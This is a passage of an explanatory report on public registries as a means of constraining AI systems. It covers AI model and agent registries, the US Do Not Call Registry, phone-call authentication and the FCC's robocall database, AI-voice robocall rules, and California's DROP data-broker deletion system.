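# Public Registries as a Means of Constraining AI Systems

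## What a registry is and how it can constrain behaviour

A public registry is an official or shared list that people must consult, or must appear on, before they act. Most countries keep registries of land, companies, doctors and cars. Governments, companies and researchers now run or propose similar lists for artificial intelligence (AI). These cover AI systems and models, the chips that run them, accidents, software agents that act on their own, and people and works that AI companies must leave alone. A registry constrains a company or a machine only through the people and programs that look things up in it and act on what they find.

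Some definitions of a registry stress the database, and others stress the duty to register. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, describe a centralised database of information about products, services, technologies or economic actors. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a requirement that a person, company, property or good may lawfully take part in the economy only once a government agency knows of it. A complete database may change very little if nobody has to consult it, and a duty to register achieves little if the entries are wrong. Hadfield's definition also leaves out lists run by private bodies, some of which do constrain behaviour.

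Registration is an old practice. As Hadfield recounts, early states needed maps of plots and names of landholders in order to tax them, and the Qin rulers of China imposed surnames from the 4th century BCE. Guilds and chartered companies later kept lists of the people they allowed to trade. Registration of products such as cars, pesticides and medical devices followed as regulation spread beyond merchants and professions. Registration lets the state see who and what is there and who is responsible for it, which Hadfield, borrowing from James Scott, calls "legibility".

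### The roles in a registry

Vehicle registration in the United Kingdom illustrates the roles in a registry. Anyone who buys, builds or imports a vehicle must send forms to the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, which may inspect the vehicle to check that it exists and matches the forms. The agency then issues a log book. According to *Vehicle registration*, the government's guide, the log book lists the registration number, the name and address of the vehicle's keeper, and details such as the make. The keeper is responsible for the vehicle but does not necessarily own it.

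In this example, the keeper is the registrant, whoever enters something in a registry. The agency, known as the DVLA, is the registry operator, which runs the registry and decides which entries to accept, change or remove. It keeps records for 48 million vehicles.

A relying party is anyone who looks something up in a registry and acts on the answer, such as a police officer checking a number plate or someone shopping for a used car. The government guide *Buy a vehicle* advises buyers to compare the seller's details with the DVLA's, look up the car's test history and safety recalls, and check that the log book does not belong to a stolen vehicle.

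Some relying parties are also gatekeepers, which refuse service, access or publication to anything not properly registered. A British business that makes number plates, for example, should ask customers for proof that they are entitled to the number, and turn away anyone who has none. The idea has a long history in law. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold parties liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from, but might be able to prevent. His examples include accountants and lawyers with fraudulent clients, and employers who hire people without the right to work.

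Gatekeepers spare the state a great deal of policing because wrongdoers need something from them. But they lose a sale each time they refuse. The motoring organisation RAC reported in *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality* that the DVLA lists 34,455 plate suppliers, many working from private homes or small workshops, with no background checks. A driver who wants a false plate needs to find only one careless or dishonest supplier.

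### Four kinds of registry

A suppression list is a registry of people or works that others must leave alone, such as a do-not-call list for telephone marketing. It protects only those listed, so a missing entry exposes the person it should have protected. The relying party must do the work of checking the list, and often does not want to.

A registry of permitted actors or products reverses this. Only those listed may operate or be sold, as with securities brokers and pesticides in the United States. Being left off is harmful, so potential registrants have good reason to apply and equally good reason to present favourable information in their applications.

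Asset registries record that a thing exists and who owns it or is responsible for it. A land registry lets owners borrow against their land because lenders can see who owns it. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a database of the quantities and locations of nuclear material to ensure that it is used only for peaceful purposes. Owners may welcome a record of their land but resent one of their nuclear material.

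Some registries record events, such as births, deaths, or the injuries and malfunctions that doctors, patients and manufacturers report to the US Food and Drug Administration. These registries are usually hardest to fill when the event is bad, because the person who knows most about an accident often has the most to lose by reporting it.

Real registries combine these kinds. The DVLA's vehicle register is a registry of assets, and it is also a registry of permitted things because the law forbids driving an unregistered car on the road.

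A registry can make registration a condition of operating without being a licensing scheme. McKernon and colleagues describe licensing as deciding who may engage in an activity, with the power to take a product off the market if it fails the licence's terms. The simplest kind of registration requires only disclosure, and the registry's operator accepts any complete and truthful form. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) relies on this difference when it presents registration as a light first step that need not bring other substantive requirements. The distinction is less clear once the operator can remove an entry for bad conduct, because staying on the list then depends on meeting a standard.

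### How a registry changes behaviour

The gentlest way a registry can constrain behaviour is by informing others. A buyer who finds a car listed as stolen declines to buy it, and no official has to intervene. This works when someone checks the registry, understands the entry and has an alternative.

A registry can also supply evidence for punishment afterwards. A speed camera photographs a number plate, and the police use the DVLA's records to find the name and address to send a penalty to. Drivers who know this slow down. Company registration has the same use. Hadfield explains that a company must name an agent and an address for legal papers, so that someone with a claim can sue it without first tracing its shareholders. But the punishment comes after the harm, and it deters only those whom a court can reach and who can pay.

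Finally, registration can be a condition of acting at all. McKernon and colleagues collect cases in which third parties are legally required to enforce such conditions. Banks must verify their customers, pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner, and American employers must verify that a new worker may work in the country. All face penalties if they don't. Hadfield and her co-authors want the same rule for the most capable AI models, with penalties for commercial buyers who do not check. She points out that revocation then becomes an "off-switch", because when the operator suspends an entry, everyone with a duty to check must stop dealing with the registrant. This gives one office a great deal of power, and a mistake there can put an innocent registrant out of business overnight.

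How firmly the condition binds depends on what the entry does. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc* (2026), treats registration as a constitutive act, one that brings a legal entity into existence. A company, for example, does not exist until it is registered. A car that is not registered with the DVLA still runs, and so does an unregistered AI model, since anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. For models, therefore, whoever supplies the hardware, customers, payments or network connection has to impose the condition.

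### Four measures

Registries as different as a do-not-call list and a record of AI accidents can still be compared on governance, tamper resistance, uptake and enforcement.

A registry's governance determines who runs it, who may read it, and who can overrule the operator. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run registries of AI models, with little outsourcing. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft as warnings about delegated oversight. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would accept an accredited private operator for a registry of AI agents, provided that it is independent of every company that builds or deploys the agents and owes duties to a court or regulator. Their own design relies on protocols that a single company, Nooriam, maintains at present, so an operator independent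 of AI companies would still depend on Nooriam. Outsiders can catch errors in a public registry, while registrants may disclose more to a confidential one. McKernon and colleagues would keep most of the contents secret but let anyone look up whether a given model is registered.

Tamper resistance is how well a registry withstands false entries and later interference. It covers different kinds of failure, so this report discusses them separately below.

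Uptake is how many of the intended registrants and relying parties use the registry. It is easily confused with coverage, which is the share of what belongs in the registry that is actually there. Thousands of people may consult a registry every day while half of what belongs in it is missing. An operator can count the entries but cannot directly count the omissions, so measuring coverage requires an independent check outside the registry. Britain does this for vehicle tax with a roadside survey. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023) put the share of vehicles in traffic that were unlicensed, meaning untaxed, at 1.3%. An untaxed car may well be registered, so this figure does not measure the registry's own coverage. A similar survey would be harder to do for AI because so much development and use happens inside private companies.

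Regulators can enforce a registry by penalising those who ignore it. The DVLA collected £113 million in fines and penalties in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office. McKernon and colleagues think fixed fines would be hard to set for AI developers, since the same sum could ruin an academic team and go unnoticed at a large company, so they suggest a percentage of turnover. They also warn that a registry without penalties for staying off it may be neither accurate nor useful, because developers save time and avoid further regulation by not registering. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly see some value in a registry even when some developers evade it, because most of those who comply will mean no harm and the ones who don't register therefore merit a closer look. That argument holds only if somebody notices who hasn't registered.

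### False, altered and missing entries

A registry can fail in its contents in three ways, and a cure for one often does nothing for the others.

An entry can be false from the day the registrant makes it, as when a keeper gives an old address or a developer leaves out a test that went badly. Protecting entries against later editing only preserves such falsehoods. To address them, the operator has to carry out inspections, compare entries with other records, or punish false statements when they are discovered.

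An altered entry is one that was correct until a hacker, a dishonest clerk or a registrant with editing rights changed, deleted or backdated it. The defence is to make the registry tamper-evident, so that others can detect such changes. This does not prevent tampering, and someone still has to check for it.

The remaining failure is that something is never registered. Inspectors who check entries will not find it, and there is no record to protect. Only gatekeepers who refuse anything unregistered, or independent counts such as the roadside survey, can reveal it.

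Even when every entry in a registry is correct, the registry can fail if things can't be reliably matched to their entries. The Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates* (2026) describes cloned plates, which carry the number of another, legitimate vehicle, and "ghost" plates, which have a film that defeats cameras. When a camera reads a cloned plate, the number leads to the genuine vehicle's record, so its keeper can receive penalties for someone else's offences. Reports of suspected cloning rose from 7,430 in 2021 to 11,395 in 2025, according to the BVRLA, a trade body for vehicle rental and leasing. One remedy is a second identifier that is harder to copy, such as the vehicle identification number on a car's body, which an inspector can compare with the log book.

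### Hashes

For digital things, a hash can serve as that second identifier. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same code, and any change gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any input, from one word to the full contents of an AI model, into 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 letters and numerals. Even capitalising one letter changes the code, which begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". There are 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, so a forger who tries altered files at random has no realistic chance of matching the one in the registry. Hashes can also protect the order of a whole list. If the operator computes each entry's code from its text and the previous entry's code, then changing an old entry changes every code that follows, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the change. Tamper-evident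 logs build on this idea.

Hashes have limits that matter for AI. A matching code shows that the data are the same, but not that they were true to begin with. Even a tiny edit changes the code completely, so a cropped photograph or a slightly retrained model no longer matches the original. A content fingerprint is a code that stays similar when someone alters a work, so it handles edits better, but it sometimes matches unrelated works. Hashing also does not hide short data. There are at most ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers, and one modern graphics card can hash them all within minutes, so anyone who obtains a list of plainly hashed numbers can work out whose they are.

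### Why scale matters

Vehicle registration can rely on forms and clerks because a car changes hands only every few years. AI systems act far more often. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, 2026), written for the internet company Cloudflare, reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, counting bots of every sort. According to figures from the security firm HUMAN Security published in Fortune (2026), traffic from agents that take actions on websites, such as clicking links and filling in forms, grew by 7,851% in a year, though presumably from a small base.

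Officials cannot approve requests from software one by one fast enough to keep up. An official who needs five minutes for each request gets through 96 in an eight-hour day. A single program that makes ten requests a second makes 864,000 in a day, enough to occupy 9,000 such officials. A registry that governs individual actions therefore has to provide answers that software can receive and act on without human help.

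*AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for a registry of AI agents, bases its design requirements on the registries programmers use to share code. Entries need a fixed structure, and the registry needs rules for withdrawing them. Publishers must prove who they are and sign what they publish, and the signatures must be publicly logged. Other programs must be able to query the registry through a simple interface. Hadfield raises the possibility that a buyer's software might check a model's registration each time it calls the model. Blycha and colleagues imagine supervising software that blocks messages to or from any agent without a valid registration.

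Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) compare an agent's identifier to a licence plate, which means little on its own but lets others trace the agent to a responsible person through the registry. Checking every agent to the same depth would be wasteful, so in their scheme the other party to a transaction may ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask for details such as what the agent has authority to do, depending on the risk. They add that identifiers must work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. Manual registration would be too slow for the shorter-lived agents.

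Automatic checking also makes gatekeepers depend on the registry staying online, which paper registries never did. If the registry goes offline, a gatekeeper's software must either refuse everyone, which halts lawful business, or admit everyone, which gives attackers a reason to knock the registry out. Keeping a local copy avoids this problem, but the copy may be out of date. A day-old copy rarely matters to someone buying a car, but it could let a program that makes ten requests a second take up to 864,000 further actions after the operator has revoked its entry.

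## The US Do Not Call Registry and the database of phone companies

The National Do Not Call Registry lists American telephone numbers whose holders do not want sales calls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened it in June 2003, and people entered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days. Sellers with a business to protect pay to consult it, but fraudulent callers ignore it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, has since added a registry of the phone companies themselves. When the FCC removes a company from this registry, the others must refuse that company's calls.

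### How the list works

Anyone can register a phone number for free, either online or by calling a toll-free line from that phone. Sellers who download the list receive the numbers, sorted by area code, but no other information about the people who hold them.

According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, a seller first creates a profile with its address, a contact person and a tax number, and certifies under penalty of law that it will use the list only to avoid calling the people on it. It then subscribes to the area codes it wants to call, downloads the registered numbers and deletes them from its own call list. A telemarketing firm that works for several sellers needs a separate subscription for each. Businesses that make few calls can check up to ten numbers at a time on a web page instead.

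A seller must repeat the comparison at least every 31 days, so a newly registered person may keep receiving lawful sales calls for about a month.

The first five area codes are free. Since 1 October 2026, each additional one has cost $85 a year, up to $23,425 for the whole country, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Telemarketers face $85 per area code as FTC raises Do Not Call*. Congress set the formula, which follows consumer prices, so the FTC has no discretion over the amount.

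A seller that unlawfully calls a registered number risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, under *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The maximum normally rises with inflation each January, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had left officials without price data for October 2025, as the White House budget office (OMB) explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Separately, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act provides for damages of up to $500 per call, or $1,500 if the violation was willful, according to the National Law Review.

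Under the *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2010) in the eCFR, a seller is not liable for a call made by mistake if it has written procedures, trains its staff, monitors compliance, and keeps records showing that it used a version of the list no more than 31 days old. This defence gives honest companies a second reason to consult the registry.

### Who may still call, and how long an entry lasts

The list does not stop every unwanted call. Political organisations, charities calling on their own behalf and people conducting surveys may still call registered numbers. A company may also call people who have done business with it in the past 18 months, or made an inquiry in the past three months, unless they have told it to stop. Sellers may call anyone who has agreed in writing to be called.

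Many people mistake lawful calls for violations because they do not know about the exception for existing customers, or do not realise that a brief purchase counts as a business relationship. Some marketers have also abused the exceptions. The FTC's *Do-Not-Call Registry Fee Extension Act of 2007 Biennial Report to Congress*, which covers fiscal years 2024 and 2025, describes companies that treated a sweepstakes entry form as the start of a business relationship. It also describes "consent farms", websites that offer free prizes or job opportunities and trick visitors into supposedly agreeing to calls from dozens or even hundreds of other companies. The FTC accepts neither as a valid basis for calls and has brought cases over both. It is helped by the rule that a seller relying on an existing business relationship must prove that the relationship exists.

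Registrations were originally set to expire after five years. In late 2007 the FTC promised not to drop any numbers while Congress considered the matter, and in February 2008, four months before the first registrations would have expired, Congress abolished the limit.

Entries are permanent, but people give up their numbers and phone companies reassign them to someone else. Each month the FTC's contractor looks for numbers that a phone company has disconnected and reassigned. It deletes a number only if neither the name nor the address on the new account matches the old one, so that people who switch phone companies stay on the list. Disconnected numbers that have not been reassigned also stay, so the registry's total is a count of telephone numbers, including some out of use, rather than of people.

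### Registrations, fees and fines

The registry held 258,515,050 active numbers on 30 September 2025. The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) reports state rates ranging from about 57 numbers per 100 residents in Alaska to 96 in New Hampshire. Few voluntary registries come close to this uptake among the people they are meant to protect. Registering takes a minute and requires nothing further.

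It is harder to judge what share of telemarketers use the registry. In fiscal 2025, 1,834 organisations paid a total of $17.7 million for access, 7,182 used only the five area codes available for free, and 709 exempt organisations consulted the list voluntarily. The total number of subscribers fell from 12,107 in fiscal 2021 to 9,725, while the number of registrations grew by almost 6%. Fewer companies may be selling by telephone, or more of them may be skipping the list, but it is not possible to tell which from the subscriber figures without a count of all the companies that make sales calls.

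Since 2003, the FTC has filed 173 lawsuits against 570 companies and 449 individuals and collected nearly $400 million from them. That averages about $18 million a year over 22 years, roughly what sellers who obeyed the rules paid in access fees in fiscal 2025. The FTC received 2.6 million complaints that year, so its average annual collections equal about $7 per complaint. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

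Most complaints concern robocalls, which play a recorded message and usually come from automatic dialling equipment. Sales robocalls are illegal without the recipient's written consent, even if the number is not on the registry. The FTC received about 63,000 robocall complaints a month in the last quarter of 2009 and more than 375,000 a month in fiscal 2017. The monthly average fell to about 92,000 in fiscal 2024 and rose to about 133,000 in fiscal 2025.

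These figures count complaints, which are an unreliable measure of how many illegal calls people receive. The FTC announced that unwanted calls were about 48% lower than in fiscal 2021, but the 48% drop was in complaints. Nobody verifies the complaints, and they do not come from a representative survey. People who have complained several times without result may stop complaining. Call-blocking software also reduces complaints, because people don't report calls they never receive. Nomorobo, a blocking service that began as a winning entry in an FTC competition, says it has stopped nearly 4.1 billion calls. Fewer complaints may therefore mean that more illegal calls are being blocked, which helps recipients, while callers make as many as before.

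The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that US consumers received just over 4.25 billion robocalls in a single month (*U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June*, 2026). Some robocalls are lawful, such as appointment reminders, and a company that sells blocking has an interest in a large number. If complaints to the FTC continued at the 2025 rate, there was about one for every 32,000 robocalls. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general counted 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025, and losses of $2 billion. On those figures, victims lose about a hundred times as much in a year as the FTC collects from violators.

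### Why lawful sellers obeyed and fraudsters did not

A company that sells home alarms or insurance by telephone has to tell customers who it is to sell them anything. It also has a bank account and an address, so the FTC can find it. In September 2025, for example, the FTC and the Department of Justice settled with a Massachusetts disability-advocacy company over robocalls and calls to registered numbers (Sheppard Mullin, *FTC and DOJ Settle with Disability Advocacy Company*). For such a company, buying the list for a few thousand dollars is an inexpensive way to reduce the risk of enforcement.

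A caller who pretends to be a bank has none of these ties. Three changes in telephone technology have made that caller's work easier since 2003. Internet calling lets callers place huge numbers of calls from anywhere in the world for very little money. Automatic dialling and recorded messages removed most of the labour. Callers also learned to "spoof" caller ID, making a false number appear on the recipient's screen, so that neither the recipient nor the police can easily tell where a call came from. Many of these callers work from abroad, where American agencies have little power.

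Raising the fine does little to change this. If one illegal call in a million led to a $53,088 penalty, the average cost to the caller would be about five cents a call, and a caller nobody can identify pays nothing. Someone trying to steal a pensioner's savings is already committing a more serious crime than ignoring the registry.

The registry cannot stop a call, but it may have made the remaining calls more suspect. Honest telemarketers stop calling people on the list while dishonest ones continue, so a person on the list has some reason to distrust an unexpected sales call.

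The FTC also sent warning letters to providers of internet telephone service, which carry the calls, and sued some of them. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed its case against one provider, finding the company immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users communicate. The FTC therefore could not rely on suing carriers under its rules as a substitute for finding the callers.

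### The do-not-email registry that the FTC declined to build

The FTC had foreseen a version of this problem with email. In December 2003, while the Do Not Call Registry was still new and popular, Congress asked the FTC to plan a similar list for email addresses. The FTC interviewed more than 80 people, demanded data from seven large internet providers and hired three computer scientists. Its *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised Congress not to create the list.

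One objection was that the list itself would be valuable to spammers. Telephone numbers are easy to find because phone companies publish directories and a machine can dial every combination of digits. Email addresses have no directory, and there are too many possible addresses to try them all. A spammer whose guesses are mostly wrong also triggers internet providers' filters. A registry of perhaps 300 million working addresses would remove the need to guess. The FTC calculated that the addresses would be worth $3 million even at one cent each.

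Ten companies proposed designs meant to avoid this by having the registry operator keep the list to itself. A marketer would send in its mailing list, and the operator would return it with the registered addresses removed. But if a spammer sent in a million guessed addresses and got 900,000 back, the spammer would know that real people read mail at the 100,000 missing addresses.

Storing the addresses as hashes fails for the same reason. Hashing gives some protection to a stolen copy of the list, but an honest marketer must still be able to check whether an address it already holds is registered, and a spammer can run the same check. This leak matters for any suppression list of private identifiers, including the one behind DROP, California's system for sending a single deletion request to data brokers. Some companies proposed planting secret decoy addresses in the registry, so that a message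 to one would reveal misuse. But a spammer's list of guessed addresses would not include the decoys, so the spammer would not learn of them when the operator removed registered addresses from that list. If a hacker stole the entire registry, a message to a decoy would reveal the theft only after the damage was done.

The FTC also objected that it could not enforce the list, because spammers forged the sender's details and routed messages through other people's computers. One large internet provider collected over 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could trace only about 2.6 million to anyone. It learned enough to sue or warn 91 parties, spending an average of 133 hours on each.

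Two other designs would have avoided the leak. In the first, companies would have registered whole domains (the part of an address after the "@"), which are already public, but this would have worked only if spammers obeyed the registry. In the second, marketers would have sent all their messages through an approved forwarding service, but the FTC feared this could have "a devastating impact on the e-mail system". It concluded that "any registry is doomed to fail" without a way to authenticate where a message came from.

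In 2004, telephone calls still seemed easier to trace than email. The FTC noted that it could frequently identify the culprits in telemarketing fraud and gather enough evidence for court. Internet calling and caller ID spoofing have since given callers much of the anonymity that made the email registry unworkable, and regulators have responded with authentication, the remedy the FTC wanted for email.

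### Authenticating the call

In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which led the FCC to require a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call begins attaches a digital signature to it, with one of three grades showing how far the company can vouch for the number the caller displays. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. With a B, it knows the customer but cannot confirm the customer's right to use the number, and with a C, it knows only where the call entered its network, for example through a gateway from abroad. The phone company that delivers the call checks the signature and can then warn the recipient or use the result to help decide whether to block the call.

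The signature identifies the phone company that vouched for the call. It does not show whether the caller is honest, and a fraudster who rents a genuine number can receive an A grade. The grade is also only as reliable as the company that awards it. Schemes to authenticate AI agents will face the same problem, since an agent with a known identity can still behave badly.

Large phone companies had to adopt the system on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, and most small ones by June 2023. Older equipment cannot carry the signature, so a call that passes through even one old network arrives without it. The FCC opened proceedings in 2025 to fix this problem.

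Do-not-originate lists deal with a narrower kind of spoofing by listing numbers from which no genuine call can come, such as those that no phone company has assigned to anyone. If a call appears to come from one of them, the caller ID must be false. Since the FCC changed its rules in February 2025, every phone company along a call's path has had to block such calls.

Unlike the Do Not Call Registry, a do-not-originate list doesn't need the caller's cooperation. The phone company checks the list, and can do so automatically during the call. But a fraudster can still display a number that someone else makes calls from, and the list can't include that number without blocking its owner's calls too.

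### The Robocall Mitigation Database

The FCC's most forceful tool is a registry of permitted actors. Every phone company whose calls reach American networks must file an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database describing its business and what it does to prevent illegal robocalls. The FCC (2026) explains in a proposal about the database that other companies may accept calls only from providers listed there. A company that the FCC removes is "effectively disconnected from the U.S. phone network", as the law firm Wiley put it in *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025).

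The phone companies thus act as gatekeepers for one another. Every fraudulent call to an American must at some point pass through a company that the FCC can act against, so the FCC only needs to identify the company that let the call in. It does not have to find the caller or act in another country.

Investigators find that company through a procedure called traceback. The company that delivered a suspicious call identifies the company that passed it the call, the next company does the same, and so on back to the source. Traceback works only if every company answers, and the rules give each one 24 hours to do so.

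The filings were in poor condition when the FCC began serious enforcement. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 providers to correct deficient filings or explain why they should stay in the database. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 companies. Each had appeared in at least one traceback as the source of a call, as the call's gateway into the country, or as a company that did not respond. On 25 August the FCC removed 1,203 more (Roth Jackson, *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes An Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers*, 2025). They may return only with the express approval of two FCC bureaus. The FCC removed another twelve companies on 30 September.

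Those three orders add up to 1,400 companies. By November 2026 the total since January 2025 was still only "more than 1,400", according to Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*. Nearly all the removals therefore came from one clear-out of bad paperwork, and the cases since then have been few. They do, however, show a wider range of reasons:

- In March 2026 the FCC removed Belthrough, a provider that had certified under penalty of perjury that it would help to investigate illegal robocalls and then failed to cooperate, as tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes.
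- TCPAWorld's *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers* (2026) reported in September on 14 companies that had not taken meaningful steps to update their filings.
- In October the FCC told carriers to block Digital Solutions, which had neither dealt with suspected illegal robocalls nor corrected its certification, according to Keith (2026), in *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*. It also banned Mexico IP Phone for using deceptive methods, as reported by D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*.
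- In November it removed eight companies that had ignored several traceback requests. Other carriers had two days to stop taking their calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

False entries are the main weakness of this registry. Each company writes its own filing and certifies its own good behaviour, and for years the FCC accepted filings without much examination. Belthrough's false promise to cooperate looked the same as an honest one until an investigator asked for help. Rules that the FCC adopted at the end of 2024 set a base fine of $10,000 for a false or inaccurate filing and $1,000 for failing to keep one up to date. They also introduced a filing fee and yearly recertification. The fines are small compared with the threat of disconnection, and a foreign company may never pay them.

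The FCC can take a long time to decide to remove a company, though removal is quick after that. The mass removal came eight months after the warning. The FCC sent Belthrough a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025, six months before it acted, and then gave the companies that took Belthrough's calls up to 30 days to stop. A robocaller can find another carrier in much less time. But there is a good reason for the delay, since disconnection cuts off all of a company's customers, including those who have done nothing wrong. A small provider may also have done nothing worse than forget to file a form.

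The owners of a removed company may also try to come back under a new name, or buy service from a reseller that has no network of its own. In May, the FCC (2026) proposed a definition of "provider" that expressly includes such resellers, along with every company that starts, carries or delivers a call. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that 49 attorneys general sent the FCC suggestions for strengthening the database later that year. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from obtaining US phone numbers directly. A company that can't obtain numbers directly must get them through another company, which the FCC can hold to account.

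It is not yet clear whether these measures have reduced fraud. YouMail estimated that there were 4.25 billion robocalls in June 2026, ten months after the largest removal, so the removal did not end the problem. Many of the 1,400 companies may have carried few calls, since the FCC removed most of them for deficient paperwork. A better test would compare the volume of illegal calls each company carried before its removal with the volume that reappeared elsewhere afterwards.

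### AI-generated voices

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall with a false caller ID, in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Do Not Call Registry did not protect them because political calls are exempt.

The following month the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent, as they do for an ordinary recording. The decision ruled out the argument that a law written for tape recordings does not cover an AI voice that can talk and answer like a person, but it created no new offence.

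The FCC then fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that had put the calls on the network, agreed to pay $1 million. Lingo had signed the calls with an A, the highest STIR/SHAKEN grade, although the caller had no right to use the number displayed. The signature still showed which company had vouched for the calls.

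In August 2024 the FCC proposed further rules that would require callers to disclose their use of AI when they ask for consent and again at the start of each AI-generated call. The FTC ran a competition for ways to detect cloned voices and named four winners in April 2024. Detection would help a phone company or a recipient who has no other reason to doubt a call, but the call's legality depends only on whether the voice is artificial and whether the recipient agreed to it. A convincing voice is harder to prove artificial.

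The 2024 ruling also carries less legal weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A judge in a private lawsuit may still agree that an AI voice is artificial, and the ordinary meaning of the word favours that reading. The FTC's own rule is narrower. It requires written consent for sales calls that deliver a "prerecorded message", and a system that composes its replies during the conversation does not obviously deliver one. Sellers using such a system must still not make sales calls to registered numbers, since the Do Not Call rules apply whatever voice the seller uses.

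Fraudsters can send recorded messages cheaply, but until recently a person had to take over once someone responded, so wages limited how many victims a gang could handle at once. An AI system that can hold the conversation removes that limit. A consent rule will not deter people who already ignore the registry, so stopping their calls still depends on the phone companies that carry them.

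## California's single deletion request to data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell personal information about people who have no direct dealings with them. This may include where someone lives, where they drive and what medicines they take. Until 2026, a Californian who wanted brokers to delete this information had to find out which companies held it and write to each one. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) counted 145 brokers, about a quarter of those registered with the state, that reported no deletion requests for 2024. Another 130 reported fewer than 100.

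The Delete Act, which California passed in 2023, replaced these letters with one online form. The law requires data brokers to join a public registry and to regularly check a second registry, a suppression list of residents who want their data deleted. Residents join that list through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) makes and enforces the rules, and the state's Department of Technology maintains the infrastructure, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2026).

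### The registry of brokers

California created its registry of data brokers under a 2019 law modelled on Vermont's, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses in *SB 1106* (2026). Any business that acted as a broker at any time in the previous year must register each January. The 2026 fee was $6,000, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. Brokers must also disclose whether they collect sensitive details such as citizenship or union membership, and whether they have shared data with foreign actors, law enforcement or developers of generative AI.

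Whoever fills in the form certifies under penalty of perjury that it is correct to the best of their knowledge. Under the regulations in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), a broker cannot withdraw its registration after January. The agency removes an entry from the public list only if the registration was mistaken or fraudulent.

A company that becomes a broker in the middle of the year does not register until the following January, but it must open a DROP account before it starts, pay an access fee and begin downloading deletion requests within 45 days. Without this rule, a new broker could operate for up to a year before receiving any requests.

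### From request to deletion

A resident first has to prove that they live in California. The Department of Technology runs a separate system for this, the California Identity Gateway, which accepts either a Login.gov account (the federal government's sign-in service) or personal details that it can check. As Kemp, CalPrivacy's director, shows in *California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)*, the gateway then sends DROP only a yes or a no. DROP never receives the details typed into the gateway, so the resident has to enter some of them again for the deletion request.

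The request contains the identifiers that brokers use to find people, such as a name, date of birth, ZIP code, email address and telephone number. Residents can add a phone's advertising ID, a smart TV's ID or a vehicle identification number. DROP hashes each entry immediately and sorts the hashes into six lists, one for each identifier or combination of identifiers.

Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download these lists at least once every 45 days, by hand or automatically. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* tells them to choose every list that corresponds to data they hold. A broker with both an email address and a telephone number for everyone in its files may use just the email list or just the telephone list, because both would lead it to the same people. After the first download, a broker receives only changes to the lists.

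The broker then hashes its own records and looks for matching codes. Both sides must format the data the same way before hashing it, since any difference changes the hash. CalPrivacy's *Working with the data* gives the formatting rules. For example, "Juan Pablo" becomes "juanpablo" and a telephone number becomes its last ten digits.

These rules cannot fix every mismatch. One list combines each person's first name, last name, date of birth and ZIP code into a single hash. If a broker has an old ZIP code or a surname from before marriage, the hash will not match, even if the other three details are correct. The person may still match on another list, so CalPrivacy encourages people to enter more identifiers.

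What happens next depends on the result:

- If one person matches, the broker deletes everything it holds on them that the law does not exempt, including its own inferences about them, and tells its contractors to do the same. Exempt data include public records and information that the person gave the broker directly.
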